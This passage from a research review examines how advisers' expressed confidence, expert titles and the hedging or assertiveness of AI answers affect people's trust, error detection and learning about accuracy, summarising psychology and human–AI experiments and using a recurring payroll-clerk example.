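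Participants learned which adviser was more accurate. When two advisers were equally confident on average but one had a better record, participants followed the better one even if that adviser was up to 13 points less confident than the other in a particular case. The ideal limit would have been 15 points.

Participants did much worse when the advisers were equally accurate and differed only in calibration. They should have followed the overconfident adviser only when that adviser was at least 15 points more confident than the other, but on average they required a lead of less than one point. When choosing between an underconfident adviser and a well-calibrated one, they should have followed the underconfident adviser even when that adviser was up to 15 points less confident. Instead, they tended to require that adviser to be about 4 points more confident. When asked to choose a future partner,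 77% preferred the well-calibrated adviser to the underconfident one.

Participants failed to make a very simple correction, which was the same number of points every time. The clerk might likewise learn that her assistant gets one answer in ten wrong, and still be too impressed when it writes "definitely". But Stanciu and Fiser note that participants may not have interpreted the slider as intended. The advisers also had no motive to exaggerate, and people might be warier of someone who did.

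People were more sensitive to calibration in an experiment with spoken advice. In Pescetelli and Yeung's task with boxes of dots, people gave a first answer, then saw one of four advisors' faces and heard a recorded voice say either "I'm sure it was on the left" or "I think it was on the left" (or right). These phrases are much closer to how an assistant writes than a percentage is.

All four advisors said "I'm sure" half the time, so none sounded more confident overall than the others. Two were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Within each pair, one advisor was always right when she said she was sure, while the other was right equally often whether or not she said it. Participants heard from each advisor about 100 times, and half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong.

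Advice that began with "I'm sure" influenced people more than advice that began with "I think". The difference was larger when the advisor was well calibrated, so people had learned something about whose confidence to believe. But they adjusted only slightly, and "I'm sure" still swayed them when it came from advisors whose confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. The advisor's expressed confidence explained about 12% of the variation in influence, and the adjustment for calibration explained about 0.4%.

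The two experiments' results may differ because participants had to learn different things. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants had to notice whether an advisor's confidence was related to accuracy. Stanciu and Fiser's participants had to work out how many points to subtract from confidence that was informative, which is probably harder. An assistant that sounds sure of everything gives its users less information than either experiment did, because they have no hesitant answers to compare with the confident ones.

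Pescetelli and Yeung saw no notable change during the session and pooled their data, so they report no learning curve. Participants must have learned from experience, because the researchers shuffled faces and voices among the four advisors. But the experiment can't show how quickly they learned, or whether a uniformly confident advisor would have slowed them.

### Judging an advisor without feedback

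Users of an assistant often never find out whether an answer was right, but research on human advisors suggests that they can still learn something about its accuracy. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) cites a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), which found that people could tell very good advice from very bad advice without information about its quality, probably because very bad advice looks implausible. Feedback on past performance helped them further.

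Checking whether an answer is plausible works for large errors. The clerk would notice a monthly salary with an extra zero, but not a plausible answer based on the wrong tax treaty. What she finds plausible depends on what she already knows, some of which she may have learned from the assistant. In their experiments, Schultze and colleagues found that people's first estimates improved after good advice on other problems of the same type. A user who learns from a good assistant should therefore get better at spotting its mistakes. But Schultze and colleagues warn that someone who always has the same inaccurate advisor might pick up that advisor's errors.

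When an advisor's errors are less obvious, people can judge the advisor by how often they agree, giving more weight to answers they were sure of. Pescetelli and Yeung call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. A person who is 80% sure of an answer counts the advisor's agreement as 80% of a success and disagreement as 20%, matching the chance that the advisor is right in each case. When the person is only guessing, both count as 50%, so the person learns nothing about the advisor's accuracy.

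A worked example shows why this helps. Suppose a user answers questions with two possible answers. On half of them she is 90% sure and right 90% of the time, and on the other half she guesses, so she is right 70% of the time overall. One advisor is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and both answer independently of her.

| Questions | Agreement with the 90% advisor | Agreement with the 60% advisor | Gap |
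|---|---|---|---|
| She is 90% sure | 82% | 58% | 24 points |
| She is guessing | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| All questions | 66% | 54% | 12 points |

All of the useful evidence about an advisor comes from the questions the user is sure about. If she counts every agreement equally, she mixes that evidence with noise and sees only half of the gap. She also can't discover that an advisor is better than she is, because even a perfect advisor would agree with her on only 70% of the questions.

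Participants in the dots experiment who never heard the error tone were reliably more influenced by the more accurate advisors, and by the better calibrated ones. Their ratings of the advisors showed the same pattern, but those differences could have been due to chance, so the participants may have learned more about the advisors than they could report.

### When agreement misleads

The heuristic works only if the advisor doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the user. Pescetelli and Yeung violated this condition in a second experiment with 46 new people by basing the computer's choice of advice on each person's first answer. One advisor was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time. Another was right 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time.

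The second advisor agreed with participants on about 79% of the questions they had got right and 83% of those they had got wrong. Agreement from this advisor was therefore a slight sign of a mistake, and should have made participants less sure of their answers.

Without feedback, people rated the advisors who agreed with them as more competent, and accuracy made no difference to the ratings. Accuracy had some effect on how much the advice influenced them, but agreement had more. Even people who heard the error tone preferred advisors who agreed with them over equally accurate ones who agreed less often. Feedback did not reliably weaken this preference.

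A third experiment, with 48 people in the final analysis, tested the role of the participants' own confidence. Three advisors were each right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant equally often overall. When the participant's first answer was right, one advisor agreed 80% of the time if the participant was sure and 60% if unsure. Another did the reverse, and the third agreed 70% of the time in both cases.

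All three advisors were equally accurate. People without feedback gave their highest ratings to the advisor who agreed when they were sure, though that advisor's lead was statistically reliable only over the one whose agreement didn't vary. People with feedback gave their lowest ratings to the advisor who agreed when they were sure. They preferred the one who agreed when they were unsure, who was more useful because support helps more when someone has doubts.

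Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated groups of agents who followed these rules. When agents chose whom to consult according to trust and rarely got feedback, those with the same initial bias kept consulting one another, and the bias persisted. The bias faded when agents got plenty of feedback or chose their partners at random. Similarly, someone who chooses the AI assistant that "usually gets it right" may be choosing the one that shares their misconceptions.

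None of these experiments varied how confident the advisors sounded overall, and participants always gave their own answer before hearing the advice. A user who asks an assistant first has no answer of their own to compare with the advice. The participants who bet on aliens were in a similar position, since they couldn't see the pictures. Stanciu and Fiser found that these participants' confidence closely followed that of the advisor they had chosen to believe, and they almost ignored how sure the other advisor was of the opposite answer.

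If an assistant's users pick up its confidence in the same way, the agreement-in-confidence heuristic becomes circular. The clerk reads a confident answer, becomes confident herself, and then counts the assistant's agreement with her as strong evidence that it is reliable. Her trust would grow fastest after the most assertive answers, including the wrong ones. Neither pair of researchers tested this combination, so this is a prediction. It would apply most to users who know little about the subjects they ask about and rarely find out whether the answers were right.

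## Experiments on expert titles and expert instructions

Advisors can also gain authority from a name or title, regardless of how confident they sound. Social psychologists have studied this for decades by showing people the same text under different names. Most of those experiments measure a single change of opinion. Experiments on instructions are more informative about learning, because participants receive advice and then find out over many trials how good it was.

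### The same article under two names

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) had students in a Yale history course read four short articles on current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. The submarine article ended with the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* in others. Five days earlier, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*. Each article had a version arguing yes and a version arguing no, and either source could plausibly have written either version, so the researchers could compare the effect of the two names on identical text.

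In Hovland and Weiss's study, the names had a large effect on whether the 61 students who attended every session accepted an article's argument. The share of cases in which students moved towards the article's conclusion, minus the share in which they moved away, was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The students learned the facts about equally well, scoring 84% and 82% on a quiz. The study had no anonymous version, so it's unclear whether the trusted names added influence or the distrusted ones reduced it.

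Four weeks later the students answered the same questions again, without warning. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, which left them almost level at about 12% and 14%. Psychologists call the rise a sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss proposed that people lose the link between an article's content and its source faster than they forget the content, so their distrust wears off first. Students who had disagreed with a distrusted source were indeed the worst at remembering its name (55% remembered it, compared with 77% of those who had agreed with it). But the sample was small, and on one of the four topics agreement with the distrusted source fell.

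The gap closed even though the students never found out which articles were right and their ratings of the sources didn't change. The same forgetting could undo part of what a user has learned about an AI assistant's errors. The payroll clerk might doubt an answer about cross-border tax because the assistant has been wrong on that topic before, but a month later remember the rule and not where she read it.

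Pornpitakpan's review of five decades of this research, *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), concludes that credible sources are generally more persuasive, but less persuasive under some conditions. Researchers have most often studied conditions related to the message and the person receiving it.

### When a title replaces scrutiny

One such condition is whether the issue affects the listener. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) played 145 University of Missouri students a recorded proposal that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some believed that the proposal came from a national commission under a Princeton professor, and others that it came from a local high-school class. There were two versions of the proposal, each with eight arguments. The strong version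 used statistics and other evidence, while the weak one relied on opinion and anecdote, such as a friend of the author's who had taken a similar exam and now had a prestigious job. Half the students understood that the change might come the following year, and half that it would come in ten years, after they had left.

The table shows how favourable each group was to the exam on a standardised scale. Students who heard no message scored −0.18.

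| Arguments | Next year, expert | Next year, school class | In ten years, expert | In ten years, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Students who might have to sit the exam rejected the weak arguments regardless of who made them. Weak arguments from an expert persuaded the other students nearly as well as strong ones did. Averaged over both sets of arguments, the expert source added about 0.1 points among students who might face the exam and 0.7 among those who wouldn't.

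A weak argument isn't the same as a factual error, but the result suggests that a title leads people to overlook flaws mainly when they have little reason to look for them. The payroll clerk has a reason to look, since a wrong answer about tax matters to her. But Petty and colleagues think people also need the ability to evaluate an argument, and their experiment was designed to change motivation. Any student can see that one friend's career proves little, whereas the clerk may be unable to judge an answer about a tax treaty even if she cares a great deal about it.

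The students also rated the speaker's qualifications higher after strong arguments (7.6 out of 11) than after weak ones (4.9), a bigger difference than the title made (6.8 against 5.7). So a title only partly protects an advisor's credibility once people recognise poor reasoning.

### Experts who admit doubt

Karmarkar and Tormala argued in 2010 that sounding certain may add little if a speaker's title already signals knowledge. In their three experiments, non-experts gained influence by sounding certain, while experts could persuade people more by expressing uncertainty. They attributed this to people taking more interest in a speaker whose tone doesn't fit their status.

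The finding did not replicate in a larger test. In *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024) repeated one of the experiments, about a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 people. Certainty made the expert more persuasive by 0.28 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.52. The estimate for the non-expert was 0.10, which could be due to chance. If anything, certainty helped the expert more, though the two effects did not differ reliably. Across both kinds of reviewer, certainty increased persuasiveness slightly (0.18), as the confidence heuristic predicts.

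Experts may still benefit from sometimes admitting doubt. Palmeira and Heath found that advisors who made several predictions seemed more expert when their confidence varied between predictions, even if this lowered their average confidence. Such advisors are also easier to learn from if they express more doubt about their weaker answers.

### Instructions that outlast the evidence against them

Unlike the studies of titles, *Instructional control of reinforcement learning* (Doll, Jacobs and colleagues, 2009) let participants test what they were told against their own results. They repeatedly chose between stimuli that paid off with different probabilities, after the researchers had falsely told them that one particular stimulus was the most likely, or the least likely, to pay off. The instruction continued to influence their choices despite their experience to the contrary.

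Doll and colleagues considered two explanations. People might learn the true odds but follow the instruction anyway when they choose. Or the instruction might distort the learning itself, so that people give too much weight to outcomes that fit it and too little to outcomes that contradict it. If people later found out that the instruction was false, those who had learned the true odds could use them at once, while those with distorted learning would have to start learning again.

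A model of distorted learning fit the choices best. In the simple model of noticing and updating, this corresponds to an error weight (k) below 1, so users remain too trusting even when they see every error.

Some support comes from people in whom this bias seems weaker. *Confirmation Bias in the Course of Instructed Reinforcement Learning in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders* describes an earlier comparison of 48 patients with schizophrenia and 38 healthy people. The patients showed less of the bias, which improved their performance on the task. Healthy people also differ from one another, and Brown University (2011) reported that certain genetic variations predict how persistently someone believes advice that experience contradicts. In *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, brain stimulation, rather than the advisor's standing, made people slower to unlearn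 false instructions.

### A bonus for following advice

People rarely get deliberately false instructions in daily life. In *The Neural Basis of Following Advice*, Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues (2011) studied advice that was honest but sometimes mistaken. 21 people made 168 choices among four decks of cards and saw the gain or loss each time. Before starting, each received a form on which an earlier player had marked a deck to choose. The earlier player's pay depended partly on how well the recipient did. Two of the decks were equally good and the other two equally bad, so there was always another deck with the same payoffs as the recommended one.

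People chose the recommended deck 41.5% of the time and its twin 21.5% of the time, and they kept this preference to the end. If the advice had only raised their expectations at the start, experience should have worn the preference away. Biele and colleagues could explain the choices better with an "outcome bonus", a fixed amount that people add to whatever the recommended deck pays:

new expectation = old expectation + a × (payoff + bonus − old expectation)

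Here, a is the learning rate. With a bonus of 8 points, a loss of 5 on the recommended deck counts as a gain of 3, so losing money can make someone more inclined to choose the deck again. Versions of the model that applied the bonus only to gains or only to losses fitted the choices less well.

The same distinction can apply to trust in an AI system. Suppose a system is right 60% of the time, and a user with a learning rate of 0.1 sees whether every answer was right. An expert title could raise her estimate of its accuracy at the start, or it could add a bonus of 0.1 to every outcome. These invented figures show how her average estimate would develop:

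| Effect of the title | Start | After 10 answers | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Higher first estimate | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Bonus on every outcome | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The higher first estimate hardly matters after 20 answers, but the bonus leaves her 10 points too trusting however long she uses the system.

The experiment with the decks is weaker evidence for such a lasting error than it first appears, because preferring one of two identical decks cost participants no money and they had no reason to stop. When the advice did cost them money, they largely recovered. Five of the 21 participants had received bad advice, and they chose the good decks less often than the others in the first half of the session. In the second half, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance, though a real gap would have been hard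 to detect with only five people.

The bonus can also be useful. In simulations by Biele and colleagues, learners with a bonus usually earned more than learners who only started with higher expectations, because they stayed with good options for longer. They did worse when the advice was often bad, the decks were hard to tell apart, and the bonus was larger than the real difference between the decks. If an assistant is nearly always right, a slight bias toward its advice may therefore do the user no harm overall, even if it makes her slow to notice the one topic where the assistant is unreliable.

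### Bad advice that starts well

Staudinger and Büchel (2013), in *How initial confirmatory experience potentiates the detrimental influence of bad advice*, studied the order in which good and bad outcomes arrive. They expected people to stick more rigidly to misleading advice if their first experiences happened to support it, and the paper's title indicates that they did. *Communicated beliefs about action-outcomes*, by Pilditch and Custers, examines how initial confirmation helps people adopt and keep beliefs that the evidence doesn't support.

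The simple learning rule can't produce such an effect, because it gives the most weight to recent outcomes. To produce it, early confirmation would have to change how people treat later outcomes, perhaps by making them more likely to see failures as bad luck.

An assistant that is usually right will usually give users early confirmation. If it gets 5% of answers wrong, at random, about 60% of users will get at least ten correct answers before the first wrong one. The payroll clerk, who asks mostly about ordinary salaries, could easily go a week without getting a wrong answer. If early confirmation affects her as it does people given a single piece of advice, she will be slower to believe the first letters from the tax office.

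### From one instruction to a source that answers every time

Someone who has received one instruction can test that one claim against every relevant outcome. Each answer from an assistant contains a new claim, and the user has to judge from these claims how good the assistant is as a source.

Outcomes also tend to be clearer for the user of an assistant. In the card task, every deck lost money half the time, so people could blame any single loss on bad luck rather than the advice. A letter from the tax office is harder to blame on bad luck, although the clerk can still treat the mistake as a rare exception. The findings on instructions should therefore apply best to advice with noisy results, such as which shares to buy or which candidate to hire. In those cases, as with the decks, people also don't see what would have happened if they had ignored the advice.

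People seem able to keep track of how good an advisor is when they get advice repeatedly. In *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, participants rated their advisor five times over more than a hundred trials. On average, they rated the advice 75% helpful while its quality was stable and 50% helpful when it was volatile. They noticed the change, but they all had the same kind of advisor, so the ratings can't show whether an expert title would have made them slower to notice it.

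*Consider the Source* compared two advisors in a game where adolescents and adults chose between chests. The advisors were supposedly earlier players, one roughly the participant's own age and the other about 43. Each claimed to be sure and recommended a chest that paid off only 30% of the time. Both age groups followed the older adult more. However, age is only a rough stand-in for expertise, and the messages also differed, because the younger advisor admitted that the task had been difficult at first. Following the older adult more overall also doesn't establish that people gave up that advisor's bad advice more slowly.

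A title such as "tax expert" may work like an instruction that the source is good. The user receives it once, at the start, and every answer then provides evidence for or against it. If she discounts the outcomes that contradict it, as people did with false instructions about stimuli, the title will slow her learning even when she sees every error. Leong and Zaki give much the same explanation for why people kept betting on a poor financial advisor.

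People may be less forgiving of machines than of other people. *Advice Taking from Humans and Machines* cites an earlier experiment in which advisors described as experts made mistakes. Participants' use of the advice fell when the advisor was an automated system, but not when it was a person.

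## Single-encounter experiments on how AI answers are worded

A language model can write the same answer cautiously or with complete confidence, so researchers can easily test an AI system's tone separately from its content. In most such experiments, people judge one answer or a short series and never find out which answers were wrong. The results show how tone affects belief in an answer and, in some cases, whether people notice its mistakes.

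### Fewer objections to a confident explanation

Park and colleagues recruited 800 people in the United States. Each saw a picture and short description of an everyday situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its verdict. A quarter of the explanations were sound. The others lacked a necessary step, contained a contradiction or included a made-up detail. The verdict could be either the one most people had given or its opposite, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

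| Tone | Reported an error, usual verdict | Reported an error, opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| Neutral | 38.3% | 62.3% |
| Confident | 31.2% | 52.0% |

Compared with neutral wording, confident wording ("definitely") reduced reports of errors by 7 points for the usual verdict and by 10 for the opposite one. Hedged wording ("might", "possibly") made almost no difference.

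Confident rather than neutral wording hardly affected people's agreement with the AI's verdict or their willingness to let it make similar judgments without human review. When the verdict was the opposite of their own view, average trust on a seven-point scale was 1.76 with confident wording and 1.78 with neutral wording. Confident wording didn't persuade people to accept moral judgments they disagreed with, probably because they could compare the verdict with their own opinions.

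### Missed errors or reluctance to object

A confident tone could reduce reports of errors by making flawed explanations harder to tell from sound ones. It could also make people more reluctant to report an error in any explanation. If it only makes them more reluctant, they will also flag fewer sound explanations by mistake.

Park and colleagues also had an AI model look for the errors. When given the same question as the participants, the model flagged 31% of the explanations with a missing step and 20% of the sound ones. When the prompt also defined the types of error, the model flagged 79% of the explanations with a missing step and still only 20% of the sound ones, so it had become better at telling them apart. An extra instruction to look for missing steps raised the figures to 90% and 50%, so it mainly made the model more likely to object, whether or not a step was missing.

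Among the human participants, 4% flagged a sound explanation that led to the usual verdict, and 27% flagged one that led to the opposite verdict. The paper's tables don't break down these false alarms by tone. The flagging rates given for each tone seem to include sound explanations as well as flawed ones, because across the three tones they average about 35% for usual verdicts and 59% for opposite ones, which matches the rates for all explanations. The rates for flawed explanations alone are 46% and 69%.

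Park and colleagues report that a confident tone lowered people's detection of every type of error, by up to 10 points for missing steps. People may also have raised fewer false alarms.

The invented example below has three flawed explanations for every sound one, as in the experiment. Both accounts of the drop produce nearly the same average. The last two columns extend the simple model of noticing and updating, and treat a flawed explanation as a wrong answer. If a share e of answers are wrong, and a user notices a share q of those errors and wrongly flags a share f of the right answers, her estimate of the system's accuracy settles at 1 − eq − (1 − e)f.

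| Case | Flawed flagged | Sound flagged | Average flagged | Estimate if 40% are wrong | Estimate if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 61% | 18% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Confident tone, people more reluctant | 51% | 12% | 41% | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Confident tone, errors harder to see | 50% | 18% | 42% | 0.69 | 0.80 |

When 40% of answers are wrong, both versions of the confident tone leave the user's estimate further from the true accuracy of 0.60. When only 5% are wrong, reluctance to object brings her estimate closer to the true accuracy of 0.95 because she doubts fewer correct answers, though she still catches fewer of the real errors. False alarms are probably rarer in ordinary use than in this example, since nobody asks the payroll clerk to check every answer for errors.

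### Agreeing with the conclusion

The verdict affected error detection more than tone did. Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice. When the explanation led to the usual verdict, 31% of people flagged a missing step, compared with 55% for contradictions and 51% for made-up details. With that verdict, 42% of people who saw an explanation with a missing step both overlooked it and reported strong agreement or high trust, compared with 9% for made-up details.

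Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the explanations that Park and colleagues collected from proprietary models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models are old, but the type of mistake is familiar. An assistant might calculate a salary correctly but leave out the step of checking which country has the right to tax it. If the total looks about right, a clerk has little reason to recheck the steps.

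### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Hedging made a difference in an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most of them could not answer unaided. Three groups saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine but based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot, and a fourth group had no AI. The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four. Everyone was allowed to search the web.

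For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A third group saw plain answers beginning with "Yes" or "No". The researchers chose which questions got hedged answers at random, so wrong answers were no more likely to be hedged than right ones. The experiment therefore compares hedged answers with plain ones, not with emphatic ones that use words like "definitely".

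People who saw only plain answers agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time, and their accuracy was 63.9%. Among people who saw first-person hedges, agreement was lower, at 74.8%, and accuracy was higher, at 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could have been due to chance. The next table, from an exploratory analysis, separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
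|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

When the AI gave a wrong answer without hedging, only a third of people's responses were correct, compared with nearly two thirds among people who had no AI. Hedging improved accuracy, but not to the level of people without AI.

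The two kinds of hedge may have worked differently. People in the impersonal group were more careful with hedged answers but did about as well on unhedged wrong answers as the group that saw no hedges (32.8% correct against 33.0%). People in the first-person group also did better on unhedged wrong answers (43.6%). Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made them warier of the whole system. Their comments fit this reading, since 20.7% of them blamed the uncertainty on the AI's own limitations, against 7.4% in the impersonal group. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again. But Kim and colleagues did not test this comparison, and the estimates are imprecise.

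If the difference is real, it matters for what users learn, because general wariness makes the payroll clerk check more answers of every kind, while a hedge that affects only one answer can direct her to the cross-border questions. But that helps only if the hedge appears on answers that are likely to be wrong. In this experiment it appeared at random, so the impersonal version lowered people's scores by about 12 points on questions the AI had got right and raised them by 15 on those it had got wrong.

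The table also allows a rough estimate of how people would do if the AI hedged all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. If they reacted as they did here, about 72% of their responses would be correct with first-person hedges and 71% with impersonal ones. People with no AI also got about 71% right, so even perfect hedging would only have made up for the harm done by an AI that was wrong half the time.

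People in the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones. This fits Sah and colleagues' finding that people check a hesitant advisor more often. However, participants were not reliably more likely to click the AI's links when its answer was hedged, so some of the extra checking they reported may not have happened.

Kim and colleagues found that hedging mattered, but it made almost no difference in Park and colleagues' experiment on moral judgments. One possible reason is that Park and colleagues spread the hedges through the reasoning, whereas a hedge at the start of an answer applies to the answer itself. Another is that people could judge the moral verdicts by their own standards, but had little basis for judging a medical fact except the AI's answer or a search.

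### When people can't judge the answer themselves

Tone also had a strong effect in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, where most participants lacked the knowledge to check the answers. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects or trivia, and estimated the chance that the AI's answer was correct. With all three models, estimates were higher when the explanation began "I am somewhat sure" than when it began "I am not sure", and highest when it began "I am sure".

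Without added confidence wording, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer is rated more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt that was missing from the text.

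Longer explanations didn't help people tell the difference. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of the AI's confidence. They also had little knowledge of their own to rely on. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions.

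Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. With these, people were better at judging which answers were right, but their own answers were no more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing the correct one. The clerk would be better off, because she can look up the rule or ask a colleague when she doubts an answer.

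### Plain statements can persuade more than emphatic ones

More confident wording doesn't always make an AI's response more influential. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI's response. The responses varied in confidence and in how many facts, sources and statistics they contained. More detailed responses moved people further towards the AI's position and made them change sides more often.

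People's beliefs moved furthest towards the AI's position after medium-confidence responses, by an average of 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 after highly confident responses and 10.6 after hedged ones. Medium confidence also roughly doubled the odds that someone would change sides compared with hedging, but high confidence had no reliable effect on those odds.

It would be easy to read this as evidence for a modest tone, but "medium" meant something different in each experiment.

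| Study | Least sure | Middle | Most sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | "might", "possibly" | "likely", "suggests" | "definitely", "without doubt" |
| Kim and colleagues | "I'm not sure, but" | None | Plain "Yes" or "No" |
| Steyvers and colleagues | "I am not sure" | "I am somewhat sure" | "I am sure" |
| Wu and colleagues | "I'm not sure", "It is not clear" | No marker | "Undoubtedly", "I am confident" |

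The medium-confidence responses in Wu and colleagues' experiment were plain statements in the model's default tone, with no certainty markers. Readers tend to take such statements as confident, so the result suggests that an assistant can be at its most persuasive without words like "undoubtedly". Emphatic words may even put some readers off. Wu and colleagues compared medium and high confidence each with hedging but did not report a direct test between them, so the 2.4-point gap between the two is less certain than either one's lead over hedging.

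The experiment also shows a drawback of hedging. On factual claims, the AI was always right, so anyone who moved towards its position moved towards the truth. Hedged responses moved people less and more often moved them in the wrong direction. They made up a third of all responses but accounted for 39% of the cases in which someone moved away from the AI's position. Because the AI made no factual mistakes, the experiment can't show whether tone affects how well people detect errors.

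Tone made more difference when people were unsure of their first opinion. That fits the findings that tone hardly affected agreement on moral judgments but strongly affected belief on exam and trivia questions. The payroll clerk knows least about cross-border staff, so the assistant's tone should influence her most on that topic, which is also where the assistant makes most of its mistakes.

### Sounding like an expert and being called one

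Kapadia and colleagues separately varied the register and title of an expert giving financial advice on topics such as credit card debt and emergency savings. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Judgment | Expert style instead of AI style | Expert label instead of no label |
|---|---|---|
| Readable, well reasoned and relevant | +0.33 | +0.19 |
| Might mislead or cause financial harm | −0.25 | −0.17 (could be chance) |
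| Acknowledges risks | −0.06 (could be chance) | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| Source is knowledgeable | +0.14 | +0.23 |

Expert style made people less worried that the advice would mislead someone or cause financial harm, even though the facts and the recommendation were the same. People who are less worried might also be less likely to look for mistakes, but the experiment didn't test this because none of the advice contained a planted error.

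The expert style used a measured tone, general principles and explicit trade-offs, and was not especially assertive. People thought it acknowledged risks about as well as the AI style did. An answer can therefore sound expert without sounding certain, and an assistant trained to hedge more might keep much of its authority.

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) report in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, a second paper on the same 285 people, that participants rated the expert style better than the AI style on nine of ten measures. Those who saw no label rated it better on eight, including trust and willingness to follow the advice, so the style evidently influenced readers even without a label.

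Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers made the texts. A language model, GPT-5.3 Instant, wrote the AI version, and the researchers then wrote the expert and online-community versions by hand. The expert version may have been better written. It also differed from the AI version in voice, structure and type of reasoning all at once, so it isn't clear which of these people were responding to.

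Labels had less effect, and labelling advice as coming from an AI or an online community made no reliable difference compared with no label. The estimate for the expert label was uncertain by nearly 0.2 standard deviations either way. If the other estimates were about as imprecise, the study could have missed modest effects.

A false label may affect how people rate advice more than a true one does. People rated the quality and situational fit of AI-style advice 0.47 standard deviations higher when it had an expert label than when it had no label. Ratings of expert-style advice changed little under other labels. Kapadia and colleagues also noticed that people distinguished between the styles most when the advice was labelled "AI", while under an expert label the differences were mostly in readability. They suggest that an AI label leads people to scrutinize advice, while an expert label encourages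 them to defer to it.

If so, an expert title could slow learning. But this comparison was descriptive, and in the first paper's formal tests the effects of style and label mostly just added together. The study also recorded only ratings, which predicted behaviour poorly in the experiments on human advisors.

### What one encounter can't show about learning

In the simple model of noticing and updating, a confident style reduced the share of errors a user noticed from 50% to 40%. Confident wording had about the same size of effect on Park and colleagues' participants, so the model's prediction of slower learning is at least plausible. However, the experimenters asked every participant directly whether the reasoning contained an error. In ordinary use nobody asks, so users probably miss more errors whatever the tone, and the gap between tones could be larger or smaller.

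Participants in these experiments also never learned during the task that a confident answer had been wrong, so the results can't show whether confident mistakes reduce trust in an AI more than hesitant ones do.

Showing people more answers doesn't solve the problem by itself. In their experiments on confidence wording, Steyvers and colleagues showed each participant 40 answers and Wu and colleagues showed 24, but the tone changed from one answer to the next, so participants could compare an "I am sure" with an "I am not sure" from the same system. The clerk's assistant sounds equally sure every time, and after a few weeks she may stop noticing its tone or start to discount it.

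The same applies to hedges. People in Kim and colleagues' experiment became more careful when they saw a hedge, but the hedges were unrelated to whether the answers were correct. Over months of use with feedback, people might learn to ignore such hedges, or to rely more on hedges from an assistant that hedged mainly when it was wrong. The experiment could not show either effect because it had only eight questions and gave no feedback.

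In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, people moved slightly further towards the AI's position later in the session than at the start, although nobody told them whether it was right. The statistical model included the order of the answers but no interaction between order and confidence, so it can't show whether tone affected this trend. On the factual claims, the AI was always right, so following it more was an improvement. If people who get no feedback also grow more trusting of an AI that makes mistakes, their view of it will become less accurate the longer they use it.

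## Repeated experiments in which an AI states its confidence as a number

The experiments on single answers did not tell people which answers were wrong. Other experiments give people dozens of answers from the same AI and reveal after each one whether it was right, so researchers can track how trust changes. In most of these, the AI states its confidence as a percentage instead of through confident or hesitant wording. A percentage captures only a small part of an authoritative style, but it lets researchers set exactly how far the AI's stated confidence differs from its accuracy.

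### Learning to read an overconfident AI

In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, participants watched coloured dots move on a screen for one second. The AI said which colour had more dots and gave its confidence to the nearest 10%, and participants judged whether it was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the percentage was the only clue.

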